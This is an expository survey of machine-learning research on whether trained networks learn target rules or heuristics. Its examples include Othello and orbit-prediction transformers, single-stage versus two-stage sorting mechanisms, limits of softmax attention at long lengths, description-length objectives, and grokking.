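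The network's errors increase towards the end of a game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves reached 7.1% by move 58. The paper also describes earlier experiments with a transformer trained on championship games instead of random ones. When researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal moves, most of the games became invalid. Expert players avoid many legal moves, so their games cover a much narrower set of positions.

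### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has also learned the law behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

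They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The predictions were poor even for our own solar system. They also used a formula-searching program to summarise the predicted forces in five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

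Their more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, measures what a network learns from a small amount of new data. In Othello, two games can reach the same board by different moves. The researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 examples, and recorded its answers for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and should often give different answers for games that reach different boards. The probe scores each property on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

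An Othello transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but the model scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. It scored lower at distinguishing boards that allowed the same next moves (0.46) than boards that allowed different ones (0.63). Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network partly groups boards by their legal moves.

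*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) offers an explanation for why probes read some squares less accurately from the network. These squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so the error on the next move does not directly train the network to represent them. The network still learns something about them because they may matter to later predictions, and because it uses the same weights at every point in the game.

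The probe measures how a network responds to further training, not the mechanism it uses for its original task. Even as a measure of learning, its results for Othello are hard to interpret. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game did not improve either score, but it did help with new tasks that depend on the board. When trained to report which colour had more discs, the transformer already trained on Othello reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the one that was not.

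Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better probe scores do better on such tasks, but they omit the signs of the correlations. Across all ten networks, their published scores show a correlation of −0.96 on one task and about −0.48 on another, so better probe scores went with lower accuracy. One untrained recurrent network strongly influences these figures. The different force laws are therefore more convincing evidence than the Othello scores.

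Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the transformer failed to learn Newton's law, but blame the way Vafa and colleagues set up the experiment. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Nearby positions therefore started with unrelated vectors, and training only partly arranged these vectors to match the order of the positions. A network that represents positions badly can't accurately calculate the distances it needs to work out the force.

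Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use two, a linear probe explained about 99.9% of the variation in the force. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's velocity, and Newton's law then determines the next position from the current position and velocity. With 100 positions, the probe for the force explained only about 90%, but other probes could read the size and shape of the orbit almost perfectly. These networks seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, which is closer to Kepler's description of the planets than to Newton's.

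These probes show that the network contains information about the force, but not that it would apply that information to a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested. An ellipse is also a correct description of these data, because each planet in both sets of simulations responds only to its sun. Describing orbits as ellipses and computing them from forces would give different results in a system where large planets pull on one another. Liu and colleagues expect networks that compute forces to do better in unfamiliar conditions like these, although the networks that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions on the familiar orbits.

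## Sorting: two mechanisms with the same training accuracy

Liu and colleagues' networks fitted ellipses or computed forces depending on how many past positions they were given. In sorting, changing only the random seed can lead networks to learn different mechanisms. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of a single design on the same lists of 16 numbers. All of them learned to sort such lists almost perfectly, but only some could also sort far longer lists.

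### One design, two kinds of network

The input is a list of K different whole numbers, chosen at random from 1 to N, followed by a separator token. The network then writes the numbers from smallest to largest. For the list 40, 7, 93, it should write 7, 40, 93. After writing 7, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is greater than 7, which is 40. The difference between the two, 33, is the *gap* at that step.

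One attention layer is enough for this task in principle. Gatmiry and colleagues used two, each with a single head and its own MLP, to see what the extra layer would learn. They left out positional encodings so that longer lists would not introduce untrained positions. In the main comparison, K was 16 throughout training and N was 256. Each network trained on about 246 million lists. It could not have memorised the answers, because there are roughly 10²⁵ possible selections of 16 numbers.

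The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained network and tested it again. Almost every network fell into one of two groups. *Single-stage* networks sorted as well as before, so they had not been relying on that layer. *Two-stage* networks got almost no lists completely right. Removing the first attention layer made every network fail at sorting.

This test used only lists of the training length, yet it identified the networks that could handle longer lists. Two-stage networks stayed almost perfect up to the longest possible list, which contains every number from 1 to N. Single-stage networks became less accurate as the lists grew.

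### One stage: picking from a blend

In a single-stage network, the attention head usually gives the most weight to the correct next number and less to a few numbers above it. Gatmiry and colleagues call these numbers the *candidate set*, and the head's output blends their vectors. Sometimes a wrong candidate gets the most weight and the network still gives the right answer, so later parts of the network must be able to pick the right number out of the blend. The researchers suggest that the two MLPs and the output layer do this, but they did not trace the computation.

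A number counted as a candidate if it received more than 4% of the weight. Single-stage networks had about 3.6 candidates per step at the training length and 8.7 at eight times that length. At the longer length, the MLPs therefore had to separate more numbers, spaced more closely, than they usually did in training.

The candidate set can grow even if the head does not change. Suppose, for example, that a head's score for a number falls by 0.2 for every unit by which it exceeds the current number, and that the numbers in the list are spaced g apart. In a long list, the next number gets a weight of 1 − e^(−0.2g), and each number after it gets e^(−0.2g) times the weight of the one before.

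| Gap g | Weight on the next number | Numbers with more than 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95% | 2 |
| 2 | 33% | 6 |
| 1 | 18% | 8 |

The head gives the right number the highest score in all three cases. It concentrates its weight on that number when the gap is 15, but spreads it over eight numbers when the gap is 1.

Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) had observed both parts of this problem in *Neural Execution Engines*. They trained transformers to sort up to eight numbers between 0 and 255, and most of the errors confused numbers close in value, such as 53 and 54. On longer lists, attention was sharp for the first few outputs but blurred after about the eighth, so the network often repeated a number. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two observations by pointing out that longer lists contain more close numbers.

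### Why rare inputs become common

The chance of a gap of 1 follows from a short counting argument. Take all the lists in which, say, the third and fourth smallest numbers are neighbours. Remove the fourth, and shift every larger number down by 1. This leaves K − 1 numbers chosen from N − 1, and any such selection can be turned back into exactly one of the original lists. Writing C(N, K) for the number of ways to choose K numbers from N, the probability is

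C(N − 1, K − 1) / C(N, K) = K / N

The same holds for every other gap in the list. With 256 possible numbers, a gap therefore equals 1 about 6% of the time in lists of 16, and 50% of the time in lists of 128. The average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1).

| List length | Average gap | Chance that a gap is 1 | Chance that three gaps in a row are all 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
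| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Single gaps of 1 are common in training. A list of 16 numbers has 15 gaps, and on average 0.94 of them are gaps of 1, so the networks train on many isolated pairs of close numbers. They rarely train on clusters of close numbers. A run of eight consecutive numbers should occur only about twice in all 246 million training lists. In lists of 128 numbers, such runs occur 0.87 times per list on average, counting overlapping runs separately.

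Crowds can also occur in lists of the training length, so testing for this weakness doesn't require longer lists. Gatmiry and colleagues gave the networks shuffled runs of consecutive numbers. Two-stage networks trained on lists of 12 or more numbers got every step right. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 got 89% of the steps right when all 32 numbers were consecutive. If the errors were independent, these networks would sort the whole list correctly only about 3% of the time. The chance that a random list of 32 numbers is fully consecutive is roughly 10⁻³⁹, so no ordinary test would include one.

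Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers, where small gaps are common, sorted runs of consecutive numbers perfectly. But longer training lists contain fewer large gaps, and the largest gap the networks could handle shrank accordingly. Two-stage networks generally handled larger gaps than single-stage networks trained on lists of the same length. The range of gaps in training limits both kinds of network, but the two-stage mechanism extends the range a network can handle to both smaller and larger gaps.

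### Two stages: a division of labour and a hint

Gatmiry and colleagues offer two explanations for why the two-stage networks succeed. One is that the layers specialise, so that the first attention layer deals mostly with small gaps and the second with larger ones.

Attention patterns and ablation both support this division. As the gap grows, the first head moves its attention away from the input list and towards the separator or numbers the network has already written, none of which can be the answer. When the second attention layer was removed, most two-stage networks still got every step with a gap of 1 right, but they could no longer sort whole lists.

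In the third experiment, the researchers redirected attention to a number they chose and checked whether the network then wrote that number. They could redirect the first head's direct contribution to the answer without changing the second head's input. At a gap of 1, this often worked, though the success rate varied greatly between seeds. It worked much less often at a gap of 10 and almost never at 20. Redirecting the second head worked nearly every time at these larger gaps.

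The gap alone doesn't determine which layer is needed. A minority of two-stage networks lost accuracy at a gap of 1 without the second attention layer. The size of the current number also mattered. In networks that sorted numbers up to 512, accuracy at a gap of 1 without that layer was near chance when the current number was small, and close to perfect only when it was above about 250.

The second explanation covers average gaps, where the layers seem to work together. At these gaps in two-stage networks, the first head gives the most weight to the correct next number about 86% of the time, and the second head does so about 99.5% of the time. Gatmiry and colleagues think the first head supplies a *hint*, an approximate upper bound on the answer, and the second head searches only between the current number and that bound.

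Suppose the current number is 40 and the list also contains 52, 57, 130 and 200. If the first head selects 57, it is wrong, but its choice still rules out everything above 57. The second head then has to rank only 52 and 57, so its scores need to fall steadily with size only within that short interval. A head without that information needs scores that fall steadily across the whole range of numbers.

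To test this, the researchers fixed the current number at 250, forced the first head to attend to various larger numbers, and recorded which number then got the most attention from the second head. That number usually lay between 250 and the forced number. It rose with the forced number but levelled off near 300, however large the forced number was. When the first head split its attention between several numbers, the second head followed the smallest rather than their average, which is useful when the goal is to find the next number up.

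These interventions show that the first head's choice controls where the second head attends, but not how much this control helps on long lists. The pattern did not hold when the hint was very close to the current number, as it would be in a crowded list. The second head's candidate set also grew to about six numbers at 16 times the training length. The first head's set stayed small, with 3.1 numbers at eight times the training length, compared with 8.7 in single-stage networks. Since the first head handles most of the small gaps, specialisation probably matters more than hints do on the longest lists.

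Gatmiry and colleagues also trained networks on lists as short as four numbers. At that length, no two-stage network extended perfectly to longer lists, though some did much better than others. Networks whose first head put more attention on the input list at a gap of 1 were more accurate on lists of 256, with a correlation of 0.77. Predicting a network's accuracy here therefore required knowing something about how it divided the work between its layers, not just that it used both.

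### How far ahead the right score must be

The invented head lost its focus because the scores of neighbouring numbers were too close together. The softmax function makes it possible to say how large the difference must be. Suppose the right item has score a and n competitors each have score b. The right item outweighs all of them together only if

eᵃ > n eᵇ, which means a − b > log n

where the logarithm is the natural one. The lead must exceed 2.3 for 10 competitors, 4.6 for 100 and 6.9 for 1,000.

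If there is a limit to how far apart the scores can be, some length will defeat any head. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that ordinary transformers have such a limit. Their inputs come from a finite vocabulary, and every layer is a continuous function, so the scores always stay between a fixed minimum and maximum. If these differ by δ, no item among n can get a weight of more than

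e^δ / n

δ is fixed for a given network, so every attention weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. The proof applies to every attention head that can attend to the whole input, whatever the network has learned.

This limit already affects some heads at about 4,000 tokens. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, on a file of that length. The spread averaged 5.7 across the heads. A head with that spread could give one token at most about 7% of the weight, even if that token scored at the top of the range and all the others at the bottom. The widest spread was 14.8, which would allow more than 99%, so some heads in the same model can still pick out a single token at that length.

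The researchers also trained a network with a single attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Sharpening the attention whenever it became too diffuse raised accuracy with 1,024 items only to 57.7%. Sharpening puts more weight on the item with the highest score, so it doesn't help when that item is the wrong one.

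One remedy is to multiply all scores by log n, as Huang, Yang and colleagues do in their theoretical model. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that this is the right rate of growth in a simplified model. With a smaller factor, attention makes all the tokens' vectors alike, and with a larger one, each token attends only to itself.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain when log n is the right choice. In the model of Chen and colleagues, all the competitors trail the top score by the same amount. Call it Δ. Multiplying the scores by β turns the lead into βΔ, which has to exceed log n. In general, the competitors trail by different amounts, and those far behind hardly matter. Hayase and Karakida therefore count the items N(t) whose scores lie within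 t of the top one, and define

Λ = the largest value of log N(t) / t, over all t above 0

If β is much smaller than Λ, the weight stays spread across the top competitors. If it is much larger, nearly all the weight goes to the top item. Their experiments confirm that log n is not always best. For the language model Qwen-7B-Chat, running on texts longer than its training window, the best factor grew roughly as the square of log n or slightly faster. A smaller model that could learn its own factor for each length learned one that grew more like the square root of log n.

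This account fits sorting better than the theorem about unlimited lengths does. The numbers in a list are all different, so a list can't have more than N of them, whereas the theorem applies to lengths that grow without limit. If scores fall by s for each unit of value and the numbers are g apart, Λ is log 2/(sg), which depends on the gap and not directly on the length. When the average gap shrinks from 15 to 1, s must become 15 times as large to keep the same focus.

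The formula also shows how a hint could reduce the range of scores a head needs. To give the next number more than half the weight at a gap of 1, the head's scores must fall by about 0.7 per unit. At that rate, they would have to span 177 from 1 to 256, but only 14 within a window of 20 numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the hint is one way a network can counteract the spreading of attention.

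A two-layer transformer can also fail on longer lists. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, trained one with ordinary softmax attention to sort 64 items. It sorted every list correctly at that length and none at 128. A version that replaced softmax with a function that can give irrelevant items a weight of exactly zero sorted 100% of lists correctly at 128 items, 79.7% at 256 and none at 512. They counted a list as correct only if every item was right, a harsh standard for long lists. A network that gets 99% of its steps right, with independent errors, would sort only about 28% of 128-item lists correctly. Their networks also used a partly position-based form of attention, so the result doesn't contradict that of Gatmiry and colleagues. It suggests that two layers help only if training divides the work between them in the right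 way.

### Finding a minimum and counting out coins

Gatmiry and colleagues repeated their experiment with two related tasks. In the first, the network had to report the smallest of K numbers between 1 and 4,096. It trained on lists of 16, which could now contain repeated numbers. Some seeds again led to single-stage networks and others to two-stage networks, but this time the single-stage ones did better on longer lists.

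Two-stage networks made mistakes when many numbers lay close to the minimum. Single-stage networks handled these lists better but had more trouble with duplicates. If the second-smallest number appears n times, all its copies have the same score, and the minimum's score must exceed theirs by more than log n. The researchers suggest that the extra layer helps a network achieve this lead, but they have not tested this.

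A rough calculation supports their view of why the first weakness matters more. On average, about 0.4 other numbers lie within 100 of the minimum in a list of 16, compared with about six in a list of 256. But any particular number appears an average of only 1/16 times in a list of 256, so many copies of the second-smallest number remain very unlikely. Longer lists therefore expose the weakness of the two-stage networks far more often than that of the single-stage networks.

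The second task was to pay out a sum in coins, always using the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount left. With coins of 1, 5, 12 and 30 and a sum of 47, the network should write the remainder after each coin, which gives 17, 5, 0. Finding each coin takes the same search as sorting, but in the opposite direction. The networks were trained with eight kinds of coin and tested with more.

Here, without the second attention layer, some networks lost all their accuracy, some lost part of it and others lost none, so they did not fall into two distinct groups. Networks that depended more on that layer tended to do better with more kinds of coin. This relationship was similar to the one in sorting, but weaker. Gatmiry and colleagues did not analyse the mechanisms for this task in detail.

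### Steering with the initial weights

Li and colleagues found that even the order of the training data could change which state-tracking mechanism a model learned. For sorting, Gatmiry and colleagues found a way to choose the mechanism in advance. They varied the standard deviation of each layer's initial random weights separately, using numbers from 1 to 128 and training 100 seeds per setting.

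| Standard deviation, first layer | Standard deviation, second layer | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Changes of 20% to 30% were enough to decide the outcome for every seed. This is probably because the layer with larger initial weights receives larger updates and becomes useful first. If the first layer learns the task early, little error remains to train the second. In single-stage networks, the second head almost never attends to the number the network writes next, as expected if it had never been trained to help.

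Steering networks towards two stages usually enabled them to sort longer lists. But some of the networks with a larger second layer relied on that layer too heavily, even at small gaps, and did worse on long lists than ordinary two-stage networks.

Task difficulty and network size also affected which mechanism a network learned. Nearly all seeds produced single-stage networks when the numbers ran from 1 to 64, and most produced two-stage networks when they ran to 512. For numbers up to 256, every network became two-stage when each token's vector had 32 entries, and none did when it had 80. Training seems to bring in the second layer when one layer can't easily distinguish neighbouring numbers. So the larger networks, which had more room for a complicated solution, more often learned the single-stage one, which failed on long lists.

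### Fewer stages and simpler functions

If "simpler" means using fewer attention layers, the simpler mechanism fails beyond the training length in sorting but succeeds in minimum-finding. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that simplicity alone does not predict behaviour outside the training distribution. The number of layers does not show which inputs a mechanism handles badly, or whether those inputs become more common as lists grow.

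Function-level simplicity reverses the ranking of the sorting networks, making the two-stage networks the simpler ones. Both kinds of network give the same outputs on nearly all the training inputs, but across all inputs the two-stage networks come much closer to the target rule, which has a very short description. The single-stage function needs a longer description because it would have to include the errors.

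Another result in the same study makes it doubtful that the number of stages causes the failures. When each layer had two heads instead of one, at the same vector size, every network became single-stage and sorted long lists. Networks with only one layer also succeeded if that layer had two heads. The failure therefore occurs in networks that rely on a single head, and adding a second head to the same layer fixes it as well as adding a second layer does.

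Gatmiry and colleagues did not work out what the second head does. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) suggest an answer in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. They studied networks with one attention layer, two heads and no MLP, which sorted ten numbers between 0 and 50. The heads often divided the numbers into ranges, with each head copying only the numbers in its own ranges. Scores can fall more steeply from one number to the next within a shorter range. When the training lists had smaller gaps between numbers, the ranges became shorter and the scores fell more steeply, roughly in proportion. So a second head may provide the same benefit as a hint, by reducing the range over which each head has to rank numbers.

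They also compared mechanisms using the *local learning coefficient*, which estimates how precisely the weights must be set to keep the error low, with a lower value indicating a simpler solution. Networks trained on lists with unusually small gaps moved to a mechanism in which one head did nearly all the sorting and the other made slight corrections. This mechanism had a lower coefficient than the division into ranges, but did considerably worse on lists with ordinary gaps. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the two mechanisms came from different training data. But the error on lists with ordinary gaps also rose as the coefficient fell within a single training run.

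A single stage can also work in networks that train on varied lengths. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for converting a trained transformer into a short program. One of the paper's networks trained on sorting inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and extended to longer ones. Its extracted program has one attention step, which favours numbers slightly above the current one, and a second step that keeps only the strongest candidate. This is close to what Gatmiry and colleagues propose for single-stage networks. The difference between this network and theirs may be how reliably the second step works when the candidates are crowded. According to one conjecture, transformers should extend on tasks that have a short RASP program, as sorting does, but the single-stage networks show that training does not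 always produce one.

These experiments used tiny networks without the positional encodings that most language models have. The candidate set and the hint are partly hypotheses, and they do not apply neatly to deeper networks. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained four-layer networks to sort, some needed one attention layer, and others needed two, three or all four. Only those that needed just the first layer failed on longer lists. The researchers found no clear division of work by gap size in the deeper solutions, and the candidate sets did not shrink steadily from layer to layer, so it is not yet known how those networks sort.

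## Why training arrives at heuristics

The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues were trained on the same kind of lists with the same loss, yet a 30% change in the initial weights of one layer could determine which mechanism they learned. A network can end up with a heuristic for two reasons. The training objective may score the heuristic at least as well as the target rule, or the rule may score better but gradient descent is unlikely to reach it. One can test the first explanation by building a correct network by hand and comparing its score with those of trained networks.

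### An exact network with a worse score

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) did this for the language aⁿbⁿ, which contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab and aaabbb. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives probabilities for the next symbol. After an a, the next symbol is another a with probability 0.7 and the first b with probability 0.3. Once the first b appears, the rest of the string is determined, so the network should predict b until the numbers match, then the end of the string.

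The hand-built network is an LSTM with three memory values, one of which holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. The network is correct for every n. The researchers also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. They varied the amount of data, the initial weights, the penalties on large weights, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and early stopping (which ends training when the error on held-out strings stops falling).

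Training used strings with n up to 21, and the researchers selected the best trained network by its loss on strings with n from 22 to 71. It was right up to n = 72, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. Over all n up to 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right. The training distribution produces a string with n of 73 or more about once in 200 billion draws (0.7⁷³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹²), so these errors have almost no effect on the average loss.

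The table gives the lowest training scores the researchers found at or near each network. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. L1 adds the absolute values of the weights, and L2 adds their squares, each multiplied here by 0.1.

| Objective (lower is better) | Exact network | Best trained network | Best trained without early stopping |
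|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

The network in the last column scores better than the exact one on cross-entropy alone, although its accuracy on the test strings is only about 65%. It can do so because a sample never exactly matches the true probabilities. If 31% of the a's in the training strings happen to come just before a b, a network that predicts 31% scores better than one that predicts the true 30%. Early stopping and dropout cannot change the ranking because they are not part of the score. Early stopping can only halt training before the network has fitted these chance differences.

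The penalties make the ranking much worse. An LSTM controls its memory with gates, which must be fully open or fully shut for an exact count. If a gate kept 99% of the count at each step, less than half would remain after 73 steps. The hand-built network uses weights of 127 to hold its gates open, and the L2 penalty for each of these weights is 127² = 16,129.

### Counting a network's bits

Only description length gives the exact network the best score. To calculate it, Lan, Chemla and Katzir write each weight as a fraction. The code for each whole number in the fraction is a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101, and the code for 2 is 11010. A weight of 2/5 therefore takes 13 bits, including one for the sign. The code for a network gives the size of its memory, followed by all its weights. The score is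 the length of this code plus the cross-entropy, which is the number of bits needed to encode the training strings using the network's predictions.

By this measure, a weight of 127 takes 19 bits. A weight of 0.637, or 637/1000, takes 43, although its L2 penalty is only 0.41. The idea is that a small weight with many digits, unlike a large round one, can store details of the training data.

This comparison favours the hand-built network for a reason that has little to do with accuracy. Gradient descent almost never produces round weights, so any network it trains will have a long description. The researchers also changed all the exact network's weights along two random directions and found no better-scoring network nearby. But almost any random change turns a round weight into a long fraction, so a wrong network with round weights would pass the same check. They acknowledge that an imperfect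 network with a better score may exist elsewhere. Finding out requires a search that tries to minimise description length directly.

### Searching for short networks

Lan, Geyer and colleagues had already run such a search in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of bits, because a tiny change to a weight can make its code jump in length, so they used a genetic algorithm. Over 25,000 generations, it made random changes to a population of 125,000 networks and kept those with better scores. For comparison, they trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations on cross-entropy, with and without L1 or L2 regularisation.

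For aⁿbⁿ, the search found a network that counts with a single hidden unit, and the researchers proved that it works for every n. Its test accuracy was 100%, and that of the best standard network was 99.8%. The difference is larger than it looks because the test strings had an average n of over 500, so a network that got everything right except the end of each string would also score about 99.8%. For binary addition, with training on all pairs up to 20, the search found a network that is correct for all whole numbers. It scored 100% on the test, and the best standard network scored 79.4%.

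The two groups differed in more than their objective. The genetic algorithm could also add and remove units and use operations such as rounding down, which the addition network needs to compute the carry. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by running the same genetic search with each objective. They included an exact network in the starting population each time. The table shows how far the final network's cross-entropy on test strings exceeded the theoretical minimum.

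| Task | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Balanced brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Balanced brackets, two kinds | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| A fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The searches with the usual objectives moved away from a perfect network that they already had. Gradient descent also moved away, but less far. On aⁿbⁿ, it raised the exact network's error from 0.1% to between 0.2% and 0.5%. On single-type brackets, where the starting network was 0.8% above the minimum, L1 regularization raised the error to 5.0%.

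Minimizing description length did not always select the exact network either. For two kinds of bracket, the search settled on a network of 327 bits, which needed 2,130 bits to encode the training strings, for a total of 2,457. The shortest network in the study that matched the true probabilities took 490 bits and needed 2,122 for the strings, for a total of 2,612. Marty and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which a learner uses a cruder model until it has enough data to justify a better one. If the imperfect network kept needing the same number of extra bits per string, the exact network would have the lower total with about 19 times as many training strings, or roughly 9,000 instead of 500.

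### When the search misses the better network

Lan, Geyer and colleagues had trained on 20,000 strings for the same kind of task, and there a correct network did score best on the objective. Their hand-built network scored 147,804 bits, where lower is better, and the best one the search found scored 148,497. The correct network keeps a stack, a memory that records which brackets are still open and in what order. The researchers suggest that a stack may be useful only once it is complete. If so, a search can't reach it through a series of small improvements.

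Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, found a much larger gap with gradient descent. They designed a version of description length that changes smoothly with the weights. It charges less for weights that cluster around a few shared values, and for weights that need little precision. They then trained transformers on parity:

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the network | Accuracy beyond the training distribution |
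|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks got every training string right. The description-length objective favours the hand-set network by a factor of about 3,000, but training from random weights did not get close to it. On a simpler task, the researchers traced part of the problem to training merging the weights into a single broad cluster, whereas the hand-set weights formed several tight ones. A better objective was not enough for parity, though other optimisation methods might do better.

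### Useful parts first

A *prior* is the weight a learner gives each possible solution before seeing any data. The *Solomonoff prior* gives a program of L bits a weight of about 2^(−L), so a 15-bit program gets 32 times the weight of a 20-bit one. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that gradient descent has a different prior, because it makes whatever change reduces the loss now and builds on it, even if a simpler solution exists elsewhere.

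Suppose a solution consists of binary choices, and a learner finds each part by guessing. If a part reduces the loss on its own, the learner can tell when it has found that part and move on to the next. A part with k choices takes 2ᵏ guesses on average.

| Solution | Total choices | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts of 10 choices, each useful alone | 20 | 2,048 |
| One indivisible part of 15 | 15 | 32,768 |
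| One indivisible part of 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

The indivisible solution with 15 choices is simpler than the pair, so the Solomonoff prior would favour it, but it takes 16 times as many guesses to find. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, so these numbers are only an illustration. The essay adds that how easily a network learns a part also depends on the shape of the loss around it.

The *speed prior* penalises slow programs as well as long ones. In one version, each doubling of the running time counts as one extra bit of program length. Other versions penalise the number of steps that must happen in sequence, so they favour many shallow computations side by side, as the low-hanging fruit prior does. Under the low-hanging fruit prior, however, a network can still learn a long sequence by first learning several shallow parts, then a part that uses their results, and so on, provided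 that each addition reduces the loss when it appears.

The arithmetic rules in Llama3-8B fit this account, since a rule that narrows a sum down to a range is useful before any other rule exists. With parity, a partial solution doesn't help, because a network that correctly combines 19 of 20 random bits still does no better than chance at predicting whether the total is odd. This may also be why recurrent networks did much better on parity when they were given a label after each symbol. The first labels depend on only one or two bits, so the first steps are useful on their own.

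Gradient descent can even be unable to find a short program. In the discussion below *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman gives the example of a pseudorandom function, which uses a short secret key to turn each input into a random-looking output. A network can implement such a function, and a learner that weighed every program would find it from little data. But if gradient descent could learn it in a reasonable time, it would also break the cryptography that relies on such functions.

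### Two clues in one image

The essay on the low-hanging fruit prior predicts that if a task has two solutions of similar difficulty, a network will learn at least part of both. The test used images that each contained a handwritten digit and a small pattern. Both represented the same label from 0 to 9, so either was enough to classify the image. The patterns were chosen to be about as hard to learn as the digits.

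The network learned separate circuits for the two clues at similar rates. Adjusting the weights could then disable one circuit and leave the other working. Performance with the remaining circuit alone was stable, but the loss of the whole network increased, so the disabled circuit had been contributing to the network's performance.

A calculation shows why a second clue remains useful. Suppose each of two circuits gives the correct label a probability of 1 on 90% of images and spreads probability equally over ten labels on the rest, and the images in that remaining 10% differ between the circuits. Equal probabilities over ten labels give a cross-entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

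| Circuits in use | Images with no clear answer | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 0.23 |
| Both | 1% | 0.023 |

The second circuit removes nine tenths of the remaining loss, so training favors adding it. In the experiment, the loss also fell by roughly a factor of ten.

This supports the prediction that networks learn multiple useful parts even when one would be nearly enough. It doesn't test the stronger claim that training would produce a longer solution made of parts rather than a simpler indivisible one, because both clues could be learned separately and were similarly difficult.

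### Grokking: replacing a lookup table

Gradient descent can do more than refine its first solution. The network that learned addition modulo 113 first memorised its training data and only later generalised. Power and colleagues reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it *grokking*.

The network first stores the answers to its roughly 3,800 training sums in something like a lookup table. It later arranges the numbers around circles, as in the Clock algorithm, and uses trigonometric identities to compute the sines and cosines of a + b from those of a and b. Each circle wraps around after 113 numbers, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder.

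The lookup table already fits the training data, so the data cannot explain the change. *Deep learning as program synthesis* attributes it to *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, much as an L2 penalty does. After the network gets the training pairs right, weight decay still favours methods that need less weight, and one trigonometric method can replace thousands of stored answers. For aⁿbⁿ, the same kind of penalty penalised the exact network because precise counting needed large weights. Whether a penalty on weights favours the target rule therefore depends on how large that rule's weights must be.

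Grokking is good evidence that a network can abandon a learned heuristic during training. It is weaker evidence against the low-hanging fruit prior, because the trigonometric method is made of parts. Each circle provides some information about the answer, and the circles can form at different times. The low-hanging fruit essay reports a repeat of the experiment in which circles appeared in sequence, though often two or three at once, which the essay says is not expected from a purely greedy search. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric circuit begins to form before accuracy on the held-out pairs rises, so the mechanism changes more gradually than the sudden jump in accuracy suggests.

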